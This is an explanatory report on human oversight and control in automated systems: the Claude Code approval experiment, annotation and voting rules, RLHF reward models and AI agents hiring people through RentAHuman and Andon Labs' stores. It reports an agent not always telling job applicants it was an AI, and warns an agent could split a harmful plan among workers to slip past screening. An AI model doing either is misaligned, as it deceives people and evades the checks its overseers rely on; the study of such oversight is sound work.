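AI agents, programs that carry out a job in many steps, have created millions of small decision points. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, long asked users by default for permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. That figure can't show whether they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% if 3% of the requests were dangerous.

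Anthropic ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each tester's session, one request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. A classifier that automatically reviews each action blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers caught only six that the classifier missed, so using both would have raised the share of commands stopped from 89.0% to 89.6%.

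Anthropic published these figures to justify making the automatic check the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers knew someone was evaluating them, and a mistake could not damage their own projects. People may be more careful with their own files. The break-even calculation also depends on how often safe commands are stopped, since a reviewer who refused everything would catch every dangerous one. The experiment doesn't compare the testers with the automatic check on how often they would have stopped safe commands.

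Still, a catch rate of 5% is hard to explain away when the commands were meant to be obvious. Outside the experiment, many users had given up some chances to object. Anthropic reports that 62% had at some point bypassed permission requests or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer.

### Why people miss the machine's mistakes

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Green describes two kinds of error that result from it. In an omission error, a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when a moderator overlooks a threat that the classifier didn't flag. In a commission error, a person follows the machine's bad advice despite evidence against it. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

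Training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives another reason for poor checking, "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention after many requests. Explanations are a common remedy, but the evidence is mixed. Green cites studies in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations. In the 2026 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, people gained more from AI that gave explanations, though other differences between the experiments could account for this.

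In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and erode the skills people need to do it. A moderator who mostly clicks "approve" gets less practice than one who judges hundreds of posts a day, but she still needs that practice when the classifier fails. Green adds that organisations usually buy a machine because it does the job better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to judge when it is wrong, which can be harder than the original job.

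Even a skilled and attentive overseer may not have enough time. Suppose the moderator must get through 2,000 posts in an eight-hour shift. A glance takes five seconds, and a proper check, which includes reading the conversation around the post, takes a minute. If she uses the whole shift, she can properly check about 340 posts, or 17%, so whoever sets the quota has decided that she will only glance at the rest.

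She may also lack information. If the company shows her the post but not the conversation, she can't see that the writer was quoting someone else's threat. The information she does have can mislead her by drawing her attention to one part of a decision. Green and Chen point out in *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts* (2020) that officials often have to balance risk against other goals, so a better prediction of risk need not lead to a better decision. Green reports that in simulated cases, seeing a risk score led judges, law students and laypeople to give more weight to risk.

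Finally, overriding the machine can be riskier for the overseer than agreeing with it. Suppose the company checks every decision the moderator reverses but only one in 20 of those she approves, and records a mark against her for each mistake it finds. She is 80% sure that the classifier has wrongly removed a post. If she restores it, she has a 20% chance of a mark. If she leaves it down, her chance of a mark is 80% of one in 20, or 4%. To keep that chance as low as possible, she should reverse a decision only when she is more than 95% sure it is wrong.

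Employers can have good reasons for making reversals harder. According to Green, some agencies require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for each one. Such a rule may reduce mistakes if most reversals are wrong, but it also discourages correct ones.

### When overseers have helped

Asking people for their own judgement before they see the machine's helps. Green and Chen tested this and several other ways of presenting a risk score in *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*. On Mechanical Turk, 1,156 people made predictions about defendants and 732 about borrowers, with each person judging 40 cases.

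Unaided people made worse predictions than the score. Showing them the score from the start closed 46% of that gap for defendants and 68% for borrowers. When people made their own prediction first and could then revise it, they closed 60% of the gap for defendants and 82% for borrowers. When people saw the score from the start, scores higher than their own estimates raised their predictions more for black defendants than for white ones. Having people predict first shrank that difference by 82%. Part of the improvement came from practice, since people's first predictions also got better as they saw more scores.

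Explaining the score did not make people more accurate. Telling them what had happened after each prediction made them less accurate, because many began to predict risks of 0% or 100%. Even with the best method, people did worse on average than the score alone, and they couldn't tell how accurate the score was with any method.

Green mentions one success outside the laboratory. Child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a score that predicts whether the authorities will remove a child from home within two years. An evaluation found that the staff were able to override many of the tool's errors. This may be partly because they had more experience of such decisions than people recruited online. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, similarly considers human judgement indispensable in lending when an application is ambiguous.

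Dividing the work may help more than having a person check all of it. In the 2026 review, combinations of people and AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although the researchers warn that this doesn't prove the division was the cause. The company could have its classifier remove obvious spam and send every post that quotes someone else to a moderator. She would then spend her time on cases where her knowledge gives her an advantage over the classifier.

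People also seem to object more often to whole plans than to individual actions. Anthropic reports that Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it proposes, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. A rejection isn't necessarily right, and a user may turn down a plan just because she has changed her mind. But she knows what she wants the program to do, though she may not understand every command.

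### The moral crumple zone

An overseer can take the blame for a failure even if she had little chance of preventing it. The researcher M. C. Elish discussed this in a 2019 paper, calling it a "moral crumple zone". Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the person nearest the failure absorbs the blame, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. The captain the US Navy charged after the USS John McCain's collision may have been in this position.

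If a moderator who reviews 2,000 posts a day restores one that leads to violence, the company can say that a trained employee reviewed it. It doesn't have to mention that she had about 14 seconds for each post. Green thinks this lets organisations praise the algorithm when things go well and blame its operators when they don't.

His main example is less clear-cut. Police in Detroit arrested a black man after a facial recognition system wrongly matched him to a suspect. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work". The department disciplined a detective and his commanding officer. But the chief had admitted the system was wrong 96% of the time.

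The officers had some control, because they could have looked for other evidence before arresting anyone, and they had good reason to when the system was wrong so often. Green accepts that they could have been more thorough, but holds the chief and the companies more responsible for choosing to use a tool with such a poor record. Blaming only the officers would leave that choice unexamined, and the next officers would get the same bad matches.

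### Control over one case and over the error rate

Each of Anthropic's testers could have refused the dangerous command, and a Kentucky judge controlled whether a particular defendant went home. So the evidence doesn't refute the view that the person at the decision point is in control, if that means control over individual cases.

It is much stronger evidence against the idea that overseers control how well the whole system works. If long sessions made the testers careless, Anthropic could have raised the share of dangerous commands they caught from 5% to 17% by asking them fewer questions, without any tester deciding to be more careful. Green and Chen found that switching between the best and worst ways of presenting a risk score had as much effect as changing the score's own performance by about 4%. The designer can foresee such effects and choose between them, while an overseer who sees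 one case at a time usually can't.

Most of these experiments used ordinary cases with known answers, and an average over thousands of routine decisions reveals little about a rare failure like the false alarm that Stanislav Petrov recognised. An overseer who slightly raises the everyday error rate may still be worth having if she would stop a disaster. But Petrov's refusal depended partly on how his job was set up, and the people who design the next overseer's job mostly determine whether she has the same advantages.

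## Do labels express the workers' judgement or the designer's?

Annotators judge each item themselves, whereas overseers react to what a machine has already decided, so if workers control anything in a labelling pipeline, it should be the labels. One way to test this is to have similar workers judge the same items under different instructions or voting rules. If the labels differ, the designer has at least part of the control.

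### The same posts under different instructions

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20, and each group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not. The first group answered the question "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" The second group decided whether each post met the criteria for hate speech, using detailed guidelines. The third group answered the same question as the second, but with only a short definition.

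| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Criteria, with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Criteria, with a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa measures how far people's agreement exceeds what chance would produce. It is 0 if they agree no more often than chance and 1 if they always agree. Correcting for chance matters because two people who each called a random 20% of posts hateful would still agree on 68% of all posts.

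Annotators given detailed guidelines agreed on nearly everything, while those given a short definition were about as divided as those asked for their personal feelings. The latter two groups also didn't differ systematically in which posts divided their members. Röttger and colleagues conclude that people with little guidance tend to apply their own views, even when the question discourages it.

A different definition of hate speech would probably have produced different labels with equally high agreement, but the experiment doesn't show this directly because it used only one set of detailed guidelines. High agreement also doesn't mean that the guidelines changed anyone's mind, since a worker who follows a policy they think is wrong gives the same labels as one who believes in it.

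Röttger and colleagues call annotation descriptive when a requester wants people's own views, and prescriptive when she wants them all to apply one view that she has written down. Descriptive labels work like survey responses, and researchers have used them to find, for example, that non-Black annotators are more likely to rate African American English as toxic. But a survey needs many respondents, and one such study asked 641 people about only 15 examples. A majority vote would also discard the disagreement that the researchers wanted to record.

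A social media company usually needs prescriptive labels, because it wants its classifier to apply its policy. The guidelines that Facebook's moderators used, which a whistleblower shared in 2021, ran to 300 pages. If workers follow rules that detailed, most of their labels express the company's judgement, as the company intends, and they use their own judgement in cases the rules don't cover.

Usually nobody can tell afterwards which labels came from a rule and which from the worker's own judgement. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators rarely keep track of the guidelines they relied on. The recorded label is "remove" in either case. If the company later changed its rule on quoted slurs, it would have to search all 10,000 posts for labels that depended on the old one.

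### Categories that come from the client

In *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020) studied firms that label images for other companies. In 2019 they spent several weeks at one firm in Buenos Aires and another in Sofia. They also carried out 24 interviews, mostly with annotators, managers and engineers who use labelled images.

One client of the Sofia firm wanted data for a facial recognition program for mobile phones. In an e-mail, the client told the annotators to draw a box around each face, mark it as male or female, choose an age group, and pick one of seven ethnicities: Caucasian, Chinese, Indian, Japanese, Korean, Latino or "Afroamerican". A Nigerian or an Iranian fits none of these exactly. The researchers expected annotators to find the job difficult, but Ali, who managed it, was surprised to be asked about this. He said that everything was clear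 and that nobody on the team had come to him with a question. The firm's founder said that if annotators were unsure of a label, the firm would ask the client and usually follow the client's answer.

Each annotator had some control over these labels because she chose which of the seven suited a face, but she couldn't add an eighth or leave ethnicity out. The client could have done either by changing a line in its e-mail.

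Miceli and colleagues think this power is hard to notice because annotators come to see the categories as natural. They call it "symbolic power", the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's term for the authority to impose meanings that people then take as natural.

A project in Buenos Aires is better evidence of the client's influence than Ali's confidence, because here the client imposed no categories. A large company, which the firm hoped to win as a client, asked for a count of the vehicles entering a petrol station in a video. The team began with five categories of its own and later added pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks. But the annotators worried that they didn't know what the client expected, and Nati, who checked quality, said they tried to guess what it would value most.

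Elisabeth, a reviewer at the same firm, remembered an earlier job where she had felt sure of her interpretation until the client corrected it. She decided she had been wrong all along. She may have misread the instructions, but the client was also the only one who could say what counted as right.

Miceli and colleagues chose firms with clear hierarchies, partly because this made labelling decisions easier to trace, so their fieldwork can't show how common such deference is elsewhere. In Sofia they interviewed refugees and migrants in English, though many spoke it poorly. Short answers like Ali's may reflect limited English as much as any acceptance of the categories. Tight deadlines also gave some annotators a practical reason to welcome clear instructions and few categories.

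Requesters can also give workers a say in the instructions. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) starts with the question "Is there a dog in this image?" Whether a wolf, a wax model or a toy counts depends on what the requester wants. Someone training a self-driving car may care only about animals it must avoid, while an online shop may want dog-shaped toys as well. In the paper's procedure, some workers first search for unclear examples. The requester then decides how to label these and adds them to the instructions for the workers who do the main job.

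In experiments on Mechanical Turk, this made the labels more accurate, meaning that they more often matched answers experts had fixed in advance. The workers influenced which questions the requester had to settle, but she chose the answers.

### When the voting rule decides

The designer must also decide how to combine the workers' answers. Suppose the company removes a post only if it is a threat and names a real person. Three reviewers read the same post.

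| | Is it a threat? | Does it name a real person? | Remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company counts votes on the verdict, the post stays up by two votes to one. With the same answers from the reviewers, the post comes down if the company instead counts votes on each condition and then applies its policy, because each condition has a majority.

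List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, discuss the same pattern in a court where three judges must decide whether a contract was valid and whether the defendant broke it. They call voting on the verdict "conclusion-driven" and voting on the conditions "premise-driven". If the company uses the premise-driven method, it can give the post's writer a reason that fits its policy, but it overrules two of its three reviewers. If it uses the conclusion-driven method, it follows their verdicts but keeps up the post even though, for each condition for removal, a majority found that it was met.

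The company can even remove a post that every reviewer would keep. Suppose it adds a third condition, that the writer is serious, and each reviewer rejects a different one of the three. Each reviewer would then keep the post, but every condition still has a two-to-one majority, so premise-driven voting removes it. List and Pettit give a similar example in which every employee of a firm would vote against giving up a pay rise, although a majority accepts each of the reasons for doing so.

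Such conflicts needn't be rare. Suppose reviewers judge 1,000 borderline posts under the original two conditions, and each reviewer says yes to each condition 60% of the time, independently. Voting on the verdict removes about 295 posts, and voting on the conditions removes about 420. The company can't predict which posts will make up the difference, but it can predict that voting on the conditions will remove more.

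No voting rule avoids the problem altogether. List and Pettit prove that a procedure can't guarantee consistent results if it meets three requirements that look modest. It must accept any consistent answers the reviewers might give, treat all reviewers alike, and settle every question in the same way, using only the answers to that question. To guarantee consistency, the company has to relax at least one of these requirements, and the reviewers' answers don't determine which one.

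### Giving some workers more weight

One option is to stop treating the reviewers alike. Suppose two workers who are right 60% of the time say "keep", and one who is right 90% of the time says "remove". A majority vote keeps the post. If the post was equally likely to deserve either answer and the workers err independently, the probability that "remove" is right is

(0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9) / (0.4 × 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.1) = 0.144 / 0.180 = 0.8.

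A company that weights votes by accuracy removes the post. It would take six of the less accurate workers to outvote the more accurate one.

To do this, the company has to know how accurate each worker is. It can use gold questions, which measure agreement with its own answers. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a way to estimate people's error rates when nobody has an answer key. A simple version works like this:

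1. The software takes the most common answer to each question as a first guess at the truth.
2. It estimates each worker's accuracy from how often she agrees with that guess.
3. It weights the votes by these accuracies and makes a new guess.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until the results settle.

The full method estimates separate error rates for each correct answer, so it can distinguish a worker who removes too much from one who removes too little.

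This method makes good sense for identifying birds, where each photograph has a right answer, but less sense for posts that quote slurs. If 70% of workers would remove such posts and 30% would keep them, the software treats the minority's view as a mistake. It may then also give these workers less weight on bomb threats, which they judge perfectly well. By choosing this method, the company accepted the assumption that every post has one right answer, which reduces the minority's weight without the company ever having to decide that it should.

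Combining answers corrects mistakes that workers make independently, but Pradhan and colleagues point out that it can amplify a bias the workers share. If each worker has a 60% chance of mistaking a certain kind of joke for a threat, a majority of three gets it wrong 65% of the time, and a majority of 21 gets it wrong 83% of the time.

### Training chatbots on people's comparisons

Most requests to a chatbot have no single right answer, so developers often ask people which of several answers they prefer. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use these comparisons to train a second program, the reward model, to predict people's preferences. They then train the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

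OpenAI trained InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, this way. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) is unusually open about whose preferences the model learned. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each request. The researchers split each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of nine answers produced 36 comparisons. To save money, they usually had only one contractor make each comparison. One person's taste could therefore decide the result, even though the contractors agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

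The researchers strongly influenced these rankings. They selected contractors partly for agreeing with them about which texts were sensitive and which answers were better, with a rough cut-off of 75%. They also wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. Most of the requests came from OpenAI's customers, whom it had admitted from a waiting list that began with its own employees.

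OpenAI's researchers say that their own preferences shaped the model, along with those of the contractors and customers. They don't claim that any of these groups was the right one to learn from. OpenAI also lists as an influence the preferences implicit in its API policies, the rules for customers who use its models in their own software.

Contractors had to prioritize helpfulness to the user when they produced the training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A contractor who followed both sets of instructions could prefer a helpful but risky answer during training and reject a similar one later, without changing her own opinion of either.

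The researchers suspected that another instruction had made the finished model hedge too much and sometimes claim that a simple question had no single answer. They had told contractors to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, and thought the reward model had learned this preference. If they were right, their instruction affected how the model talked to every user, though apparently not in a way they had foreseen. Once they knew about the link, they could control the hedging by rewriting the instruction.

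### A voting rule nobody chose

A reward model has to turn many people's comparisons into one score for each answer. The standard formula gives answer a the score u(a) and assumes that the chance of someone preferring a to b is

P(a over b) = exp(u(a)) / (exp(u(a)) + exp(u(b))).

This is reasonable if everyone has roughly the same preferences and sometimes slips. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that if people really disagree and the reward model has no information about who made which comparison, its scores rank the answers by Borda count. Under this voting rule, with three options, a voter's first choice gets two points, her second one and her last none.

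Suppose 51 annotators rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 49 rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Points from the 51 | Points from the 49 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 102 | 0 | 102 |
| B | 51 | 98 | 149 |
| C | 0 | 49 | 49 |

A majority of the 100 annotators prefers A to each alternative, by 51 votes to 49 in both cases. But B has the most points, and the chatbot learns to give answer B. The formula's best-fitting scores are about 0 for A, 0.71 for B and −0.80 for C. B's score is so high because all 100 annotators prefer it to C. From these scores, the reward model predicts that 67% of people prefer B to A, but only 49% do.

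B may well be the better choice, since nobody ranks it last, whereas 49 people rank A last. But the developers may not realise that they have picked a voting rule. They can also change the winner without consulting anyone. A would have won if they had asked only about A and B, but B wins when they add C, which nobody ranks first.

Comparisons also leave out how much people care. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college admissions chatbot whose users mostly come from high-income families. Most users would prefer not to read about Pell Grants, which are aid for low-income students. Suppose the information annoys 80 students by one point each and helps the other 20 by ten points each. The total benefit is 200 points and the total annoyance is 80, but the students would vote 80 to 20 against including it. The researchers prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons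 alone. They add that favouring people with strong preferences can also be dangerous, since the strongest preferences may be extreme ones.

Annotators could exploit the Borda rule by lying. If the 51 who prefer A pretend to like C better than B, B falls to 98 points, C rises to 100, and A wins with 102. At least 48 of the 51 would have to lie for this to work. That would be hard to arrange, because annotators seldom know how others have voted, and people with odd rankings might not pass a selection test like OpenAI's.

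The proof assumes unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, so real reward models may follow the Borda count only roughly. Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested reward models on real comparisons from Anthropic, in which some annotators had chosen the more helpful of two answers and others the more harmless. The researchers then gave the reward models pairs of responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer.

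| Comparisons used for training | Preferred the harmful response | Correctly picked the more helpful answer |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |

A developer can therefore make a reward model much more or less tolerant of harmful answers by choosing which instructions the annotators follow.

As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues estimate a range of scores for each answer instead of a single score, and judge the answer by the low end. The best version preferred the harmful response only 13.4% of the time and was nearly as good at judging helpfulness. Someone still has to decide how far disagreement should count against an answer.

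### Rubrics, constitutions and AI graders

In 2025 and 2026, researchers increasingly trained models on written standards as well as on people's comparisons. Software can't check medical advice the way it checks the answer to a sum, so an expert can write a list of criteria for a good answer, called a rubric, and a language model can grade each answer against it.

In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), every request has its own criteria, each with a weight. In the simplest case, a criterion c is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, and the reward is

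r = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ.

A sum with one right answer is the special case of a single criterion.

Suppose someone asks a chatbot about chest pain. The rubric gives five points for telling him to call an ambulance, three for explaining the possible causes and two for plain language. Two answers are both in plain language. The first mentions the ambulance but not the causes, and gets seven points. The second explains the causes but doesn't mention the ambulance, and gets five. If the expert swaps the first two weights, the second answer wins by seven points to five, although the grader has judged every criterion as before.

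The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) describes mathematics rubrics that penalise bad reasoning even when the final answer is right. It also describes work that used experts' rubrics to train models of very different sizes to follow complex instructions. *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) uses rubrics to give "dense" rewards, meaning frequent feedback instead of a single score at the end.

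In a method that Anthropic described in 2022, a language model compared two answers using a constitution, which is a list of general principles. The model's choices replaced people's comparisons about harmlessness, but people still supplied the comparisons about helpfulness.

These methods may only reveal control that designers already had. InstructGPT's researchers had a great deal of influence through their selection tests, instructions and chat room. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) argues that splitting quality into explicit criteria makes such supervision easier to interpret. Röttger and colleagues defend written guidelines on similar grounds, since people can examine and challenge a belief once it is written down. A grader that marks each criterion separately can also keep a record of those marks, which annotators usually don't, so a company that changes a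 rule can find the scores it affects. But outsiders can challenge a rubric only if they can read it, and a company may keep its rubrics private.

Some control does move, however. OpenAI's contractors used their own judgement when the instructions didn't cover a case, and their frequent disagreements suggest that this happened often. When a language model grades instead, the expert who writes the rubric settles the cases she foresees, and the rest depend on the model. If the rubric requires "plain language", what counts as plain depends partly on how another company trained the model, much as it would if an annotator secretly pasted her tasks into a chatbot.

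The experts who write the criteria may be hired workers themselves. They have more control than annotators because a single criterion affects every answer to a request. But they gain only part of the control that annotators lose, since the firm that pays them can still change a criterion's weight or drop the criterion.

AI grading can also hide how vague a rule is. In the hate speech experiment, people's low agreement showed that the short definition left much to interpretation. A single model might apply the same definition consistently, and nobody could tell from that whether its labels came from the definition or from its training. Developers could check by having several models and people grade the same answers, then looking at where they disagree.

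### Someone has to set a standard

Defenders of detailed instructions can reply that labels would be worse without them. If half of all workers would remove a quoted slur and the company follows the majority of three workers chosen at random, two users who post the same sentence have an even chance of getting opposite results. Letting the workers follow their own views helps neither user. The company's classifier would also have no consistent policy to learn. Röttger and colleagues warn that a requester who doesn't choose between collecting people's own views and applying a single standard ends up with data that represents neither.

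This is a good argument for having a standard, but it doesn't show that the requester must set it. Pradhan and colleagues describe how the Linguistic Data Consortium, which produces data for language research, develops its guidelines. Trusted annotators label a sample, discuss the unclear cases and their disagreements, and agree on how to resolve them. The guidelines then change to match, and the process repeats. This takes more work than sending tasks to strangers, and it needs annotators who stay long enough to talk to one another.

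The social media company could let a group of its annotators decide the rule on quoted slurs in this way. The labels would then express a judgement the annotators had reached together, although each would still have to apply the rule to posts where she disagreed with it.

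## Who gives the orders when software hires people?

An annotator knows the rules she has to follow, even those she disagrees with, but she may have no idea what her work is for. In *Ubiquitous Human Computing* (2008), the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain warned that people who do small tasks online may be helping with something they would reject if they knew about it. Dividing a job into small tasks makes this easy, because a task can look the same whatever its purpose. Workers who judge whether two photographs show the same person could be helping to find a missing child or to identify people who went to a banned demonstration.

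The Intercept reported a case of this kind in 2019. Crowd workers had not been told that the images they labelled were for Project Maven, a US Defense Department programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google, which was working on the programme, got the labels through Figure Eight, the firm formerly called CrowdFlower. When Google's own employees learned about Maven in 2018, thousands of them signed a letter of protest, and Google decided not to renew its contract. The crowd workers never had the chance to decide whether to protest. Some might have had no objection, and a protest might have achieved less because Google could replace them much more easily than its employees.

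Somebody at Google knew what the labels were for, but an AI agent may post a task that no person has thought about.

### How an agent hires someone

RentAHuman, a marketplace that opened in February 2026, lets AI agents hire people for jobs that need a body. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* described it as probably a gimmick. According to Financial Express' *Beyond the bot*, the site's early figures showed more than 160,000 people looking for work and 81 agents offering it, or about 2,000 people for each agent. The site later claimed more than 787,000 profiles, though someone with a profile may never have been hired there.

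An agent connects to the marketplace through an interface made for programs. RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* describes four steps:

1. The requester posts a task with a place, a budget and the proof it wants, such as a photograph.
2. People apply. The requester picks one of them, or lets its agent choose.
3. The worker does the job and sends the proof.
4. The requester checks the proof and releases the payment from escrow, which means that the platform has been holding the money until then.

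Financial Express reports that an agent can select the worker, send the instructions and release the payment by itself. The account owner may therefore approve every step or none.

As on Mechanical Turk, the worker needs the requester's approval to get paid. Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) report in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* that one of them applied for a task that involved following an Instagram page, followed the page and sent a screenshot. The requester never accepted the application, so he wasn't paid. A requester can therefore get a task done without hiring anyone, though a single attempt can't show how often this happens.

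### How many requesters are agents?

Two studies of who posts the tasks seem to conflict. Mehta and Deshkumar collected 303 listings on February 20, 2026, and found that 99 had come through programmatic channels, which are connections built for software, rather than through the website. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined 779 listings from May 31, all but one of them from RentAHuman, and found that only 72 had a label naming an agent or bot as the requester.

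| | February, 303 listings | May, 779 listings |
|---|---|---|
| Came through a programmatic channel | 99 (33%) | No figure |
| Label: human | 300 (99%) | 676 (87%) |
| Label: agent or bot | 0 | 72 (9%) |
| Any other label | 3 (1%) | 31 (4%) |

The two studies measured different things, so they don't show that agents became rarer between February and May. The channel is how a listing reached the platform, and RentAHuman's server records it automatically. The label describes the account, and either the user or the platform sets it. In February, all 99 listings from programmatic channels carried the label "human". Counting by label that month would have found no agents, while counting by channel would have suggested that agents posted a third of the tasks.

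Neither measure shows whether a person decided to post a particular task. A person can write 20 listings and upload them with a short program, and an agent can use the website through an ordinary browser. The labels are also hard to interpret. In YeckehZaare's data, one display name appeared on 36 of the 72 listings with an agent label and on 13 with a human label. Several requesters may have shared that name, or one requester may have used both labels.

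Other evidence suggests that software wrote some of the tasks. Mehta and Deshkumar found one account that posted 20 listings a median of 28 seconds apart, under three names, including "Claude". Another automated system asked workers to phone a public library and confirm its opening hours. Some of its listings gave 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself, as the place to send the result. A worker who tried this would have reached only her own machine, which suggests that nobody read the instructions before they were posted.

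RentAHuman's founder, Alexander Liteplo, told the newspaper El País that most listings come from "humans who run or use agents", which fits both studies. *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) also quotes him as saying that users identify themselves as agents or humans. A person who runs an agent could reasonably choose either label.

### Walking in circles in Porto

Pérez Colomé describes a listing that paid €9, with instructions to go to the square in front of Porto City Hall, walk slowly in circles for ten minutes and record a video. Somebody did the task, though the listing gave no reason for it.

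The video might have been for an art project, or for training a program that tracks pedestrians. The requester might only have wanted to see whether a stranger would obey. The worker controlled how the walk went but had no way to judge what it was for. A reliable "human" label on the listing would not have helped, because the worker still wouldn't have known why the person wanted someone to walk in circles.

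It can also be hard to tell from a task who ordered it. In Budapest, someone earned $70 for standing in a square for two hours with a sign that said "An AI hired me for this job." The offer came from Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist who wanted to try the platform.

Requesters, meanwhile, learn a good deal about workers. YeckehZaare found that 31% of listings asked for proof of the worker's identity and 24% for the use of a personal account, such as a social media profile. Nearly half required some action in the physical world, including 75% of listings with an agent label and 45% of those with a human label. YeckehZaare doesn't treat this difference as confirmed, because the agent listings came from only 20 display names and many were for one kind of work, research fieldwork.

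Some requesters have reason to hide their purpose. Mehta and Deshkumar found listings that appeared to involve fraud, impersonation or gathering information about others. Seven simple screening rules would have flagged 52 of the 303 listings, with one false alarm. But rules that look for suspicious wording can't catch a harmful plan if each task looks innocent. JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent*, a commentary by an Iranian lawyer, warns that an agent could split such a plan among many workers much faster than a person could.

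### An AI system as the boss

The Porto listing contains no information about the requester. More is known about the trials run by Andon Labs, a San Francisco startup that tests AI agents by putting them in charge of real businesses. In 2026 it opened a shop called Andon Market, managed by an agent named Luna, which runs on Anthropic's Claude. The founders told Luna to make a profit. They signed a three-year lease at $7,500 a month and gave the agent $100,000 and a corporate card, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026).

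The agent chose the stock, the prices and the opening hours. Blooloop reports that it also found painters on Yelp, gave them instructions by phone and paid them afterwards. To hire the shop's permanent staff, it advertised on the job site Indeed and held the interviews itself, offering some applicants a job after one call of five to 15 minutes. It didn't always disclose that it was an AI unless an applicant asked, according to The Next Web's *The AI store manager fired its first human* (2026).

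People had more say when the shop dismissed somebody. One employee had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. The agent had written an attendance policy months earlier, and had issued warnings and arranged extra training, but then lost track of the policy. Someone at Andon Labs told it to search its memory for the policy and assess whether the worker was still a good fit. The agent first suggested a formal warning and later recommended dismissal, according to Ynetnews' *AI agent put in charge of human workers*. People at the lab reviewed the recommendation and carried it out.

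The lab could have rejected the recommendation, so it controlled the dismissal. It also had a lot of control over the timing, because the worker had been late for months before the lab stepped in. The agent's part is harder to assess because, according to Ynetnews, a manager told it the policy had to be enforced, which would have pushed it towards a stricter answer. Lukas Petersson, one of the founders, thinks a human boss would have fired the worker much sooner.

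Andon Labs, not the agent, legally employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay. The company said in its launch post, quoted in Fortune (2026), that no one's livelihood depends on an AI's judgement alone. The painters were gig workers, so a guarantee for employees may not have covered them.

The Next Web concludes that every important decision so far has followed a human prompt. This fits the dismissal better than the hiring, where the lab set the goal but the agent ran the interviews. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in the agent's name, claims that the agent makes most of its dozens of daily decisions without human input and asks "the Board" when it gets stuck. This is the shop's own account, and a lab that wants to demonstrate autonomy has a reason to stress it.

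Employees can correct a software manager if they see enough of the business. Andon Labs also ran a café in Stockholm under an agent called Mona, which ordered 120 eggs although the café had no stove. According to the lab's account, quoted in Willison's *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (2026), the agent suggested cooking them in a high-speed oven, and the staff pointed out that the eggs would probably explode. The baristas could see that the order made no sense because they knew the kitchen, while the worker in Porto had only the instructions to go on.

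An employee who sees a problem can't solve it without the authority to do so. The Next Web reports that two visitors to the San Francisco shop found the agent offline, and that the employee on duty couldn't sell them anything because nobody had authorised the staff to take payments.

### From the worker to the model's developer

On RentAHuman, up to five parties stand between a task and its purpose. The account holder is the person or firm whose account the AI agent uses, and the model developer is the company that made the agent's model.

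| Party | What it can find out | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Worker | The instructions, the pay and a display name | Her own part of the job |
| Platform | All the listings on an account and the channel they came through | A listing, an account or a whole type of task |
| Agent | The goal it has received and the workers' answers | Its own next step, if its model or instructions lead it to |
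| Account holder | The goal and, if she looks, everything the agent posts | The agent, its budget and its access to the platform |
| Model developer | The requests that reach the model, if the developer runs it | Requests that the model refuses, or a customer's access |

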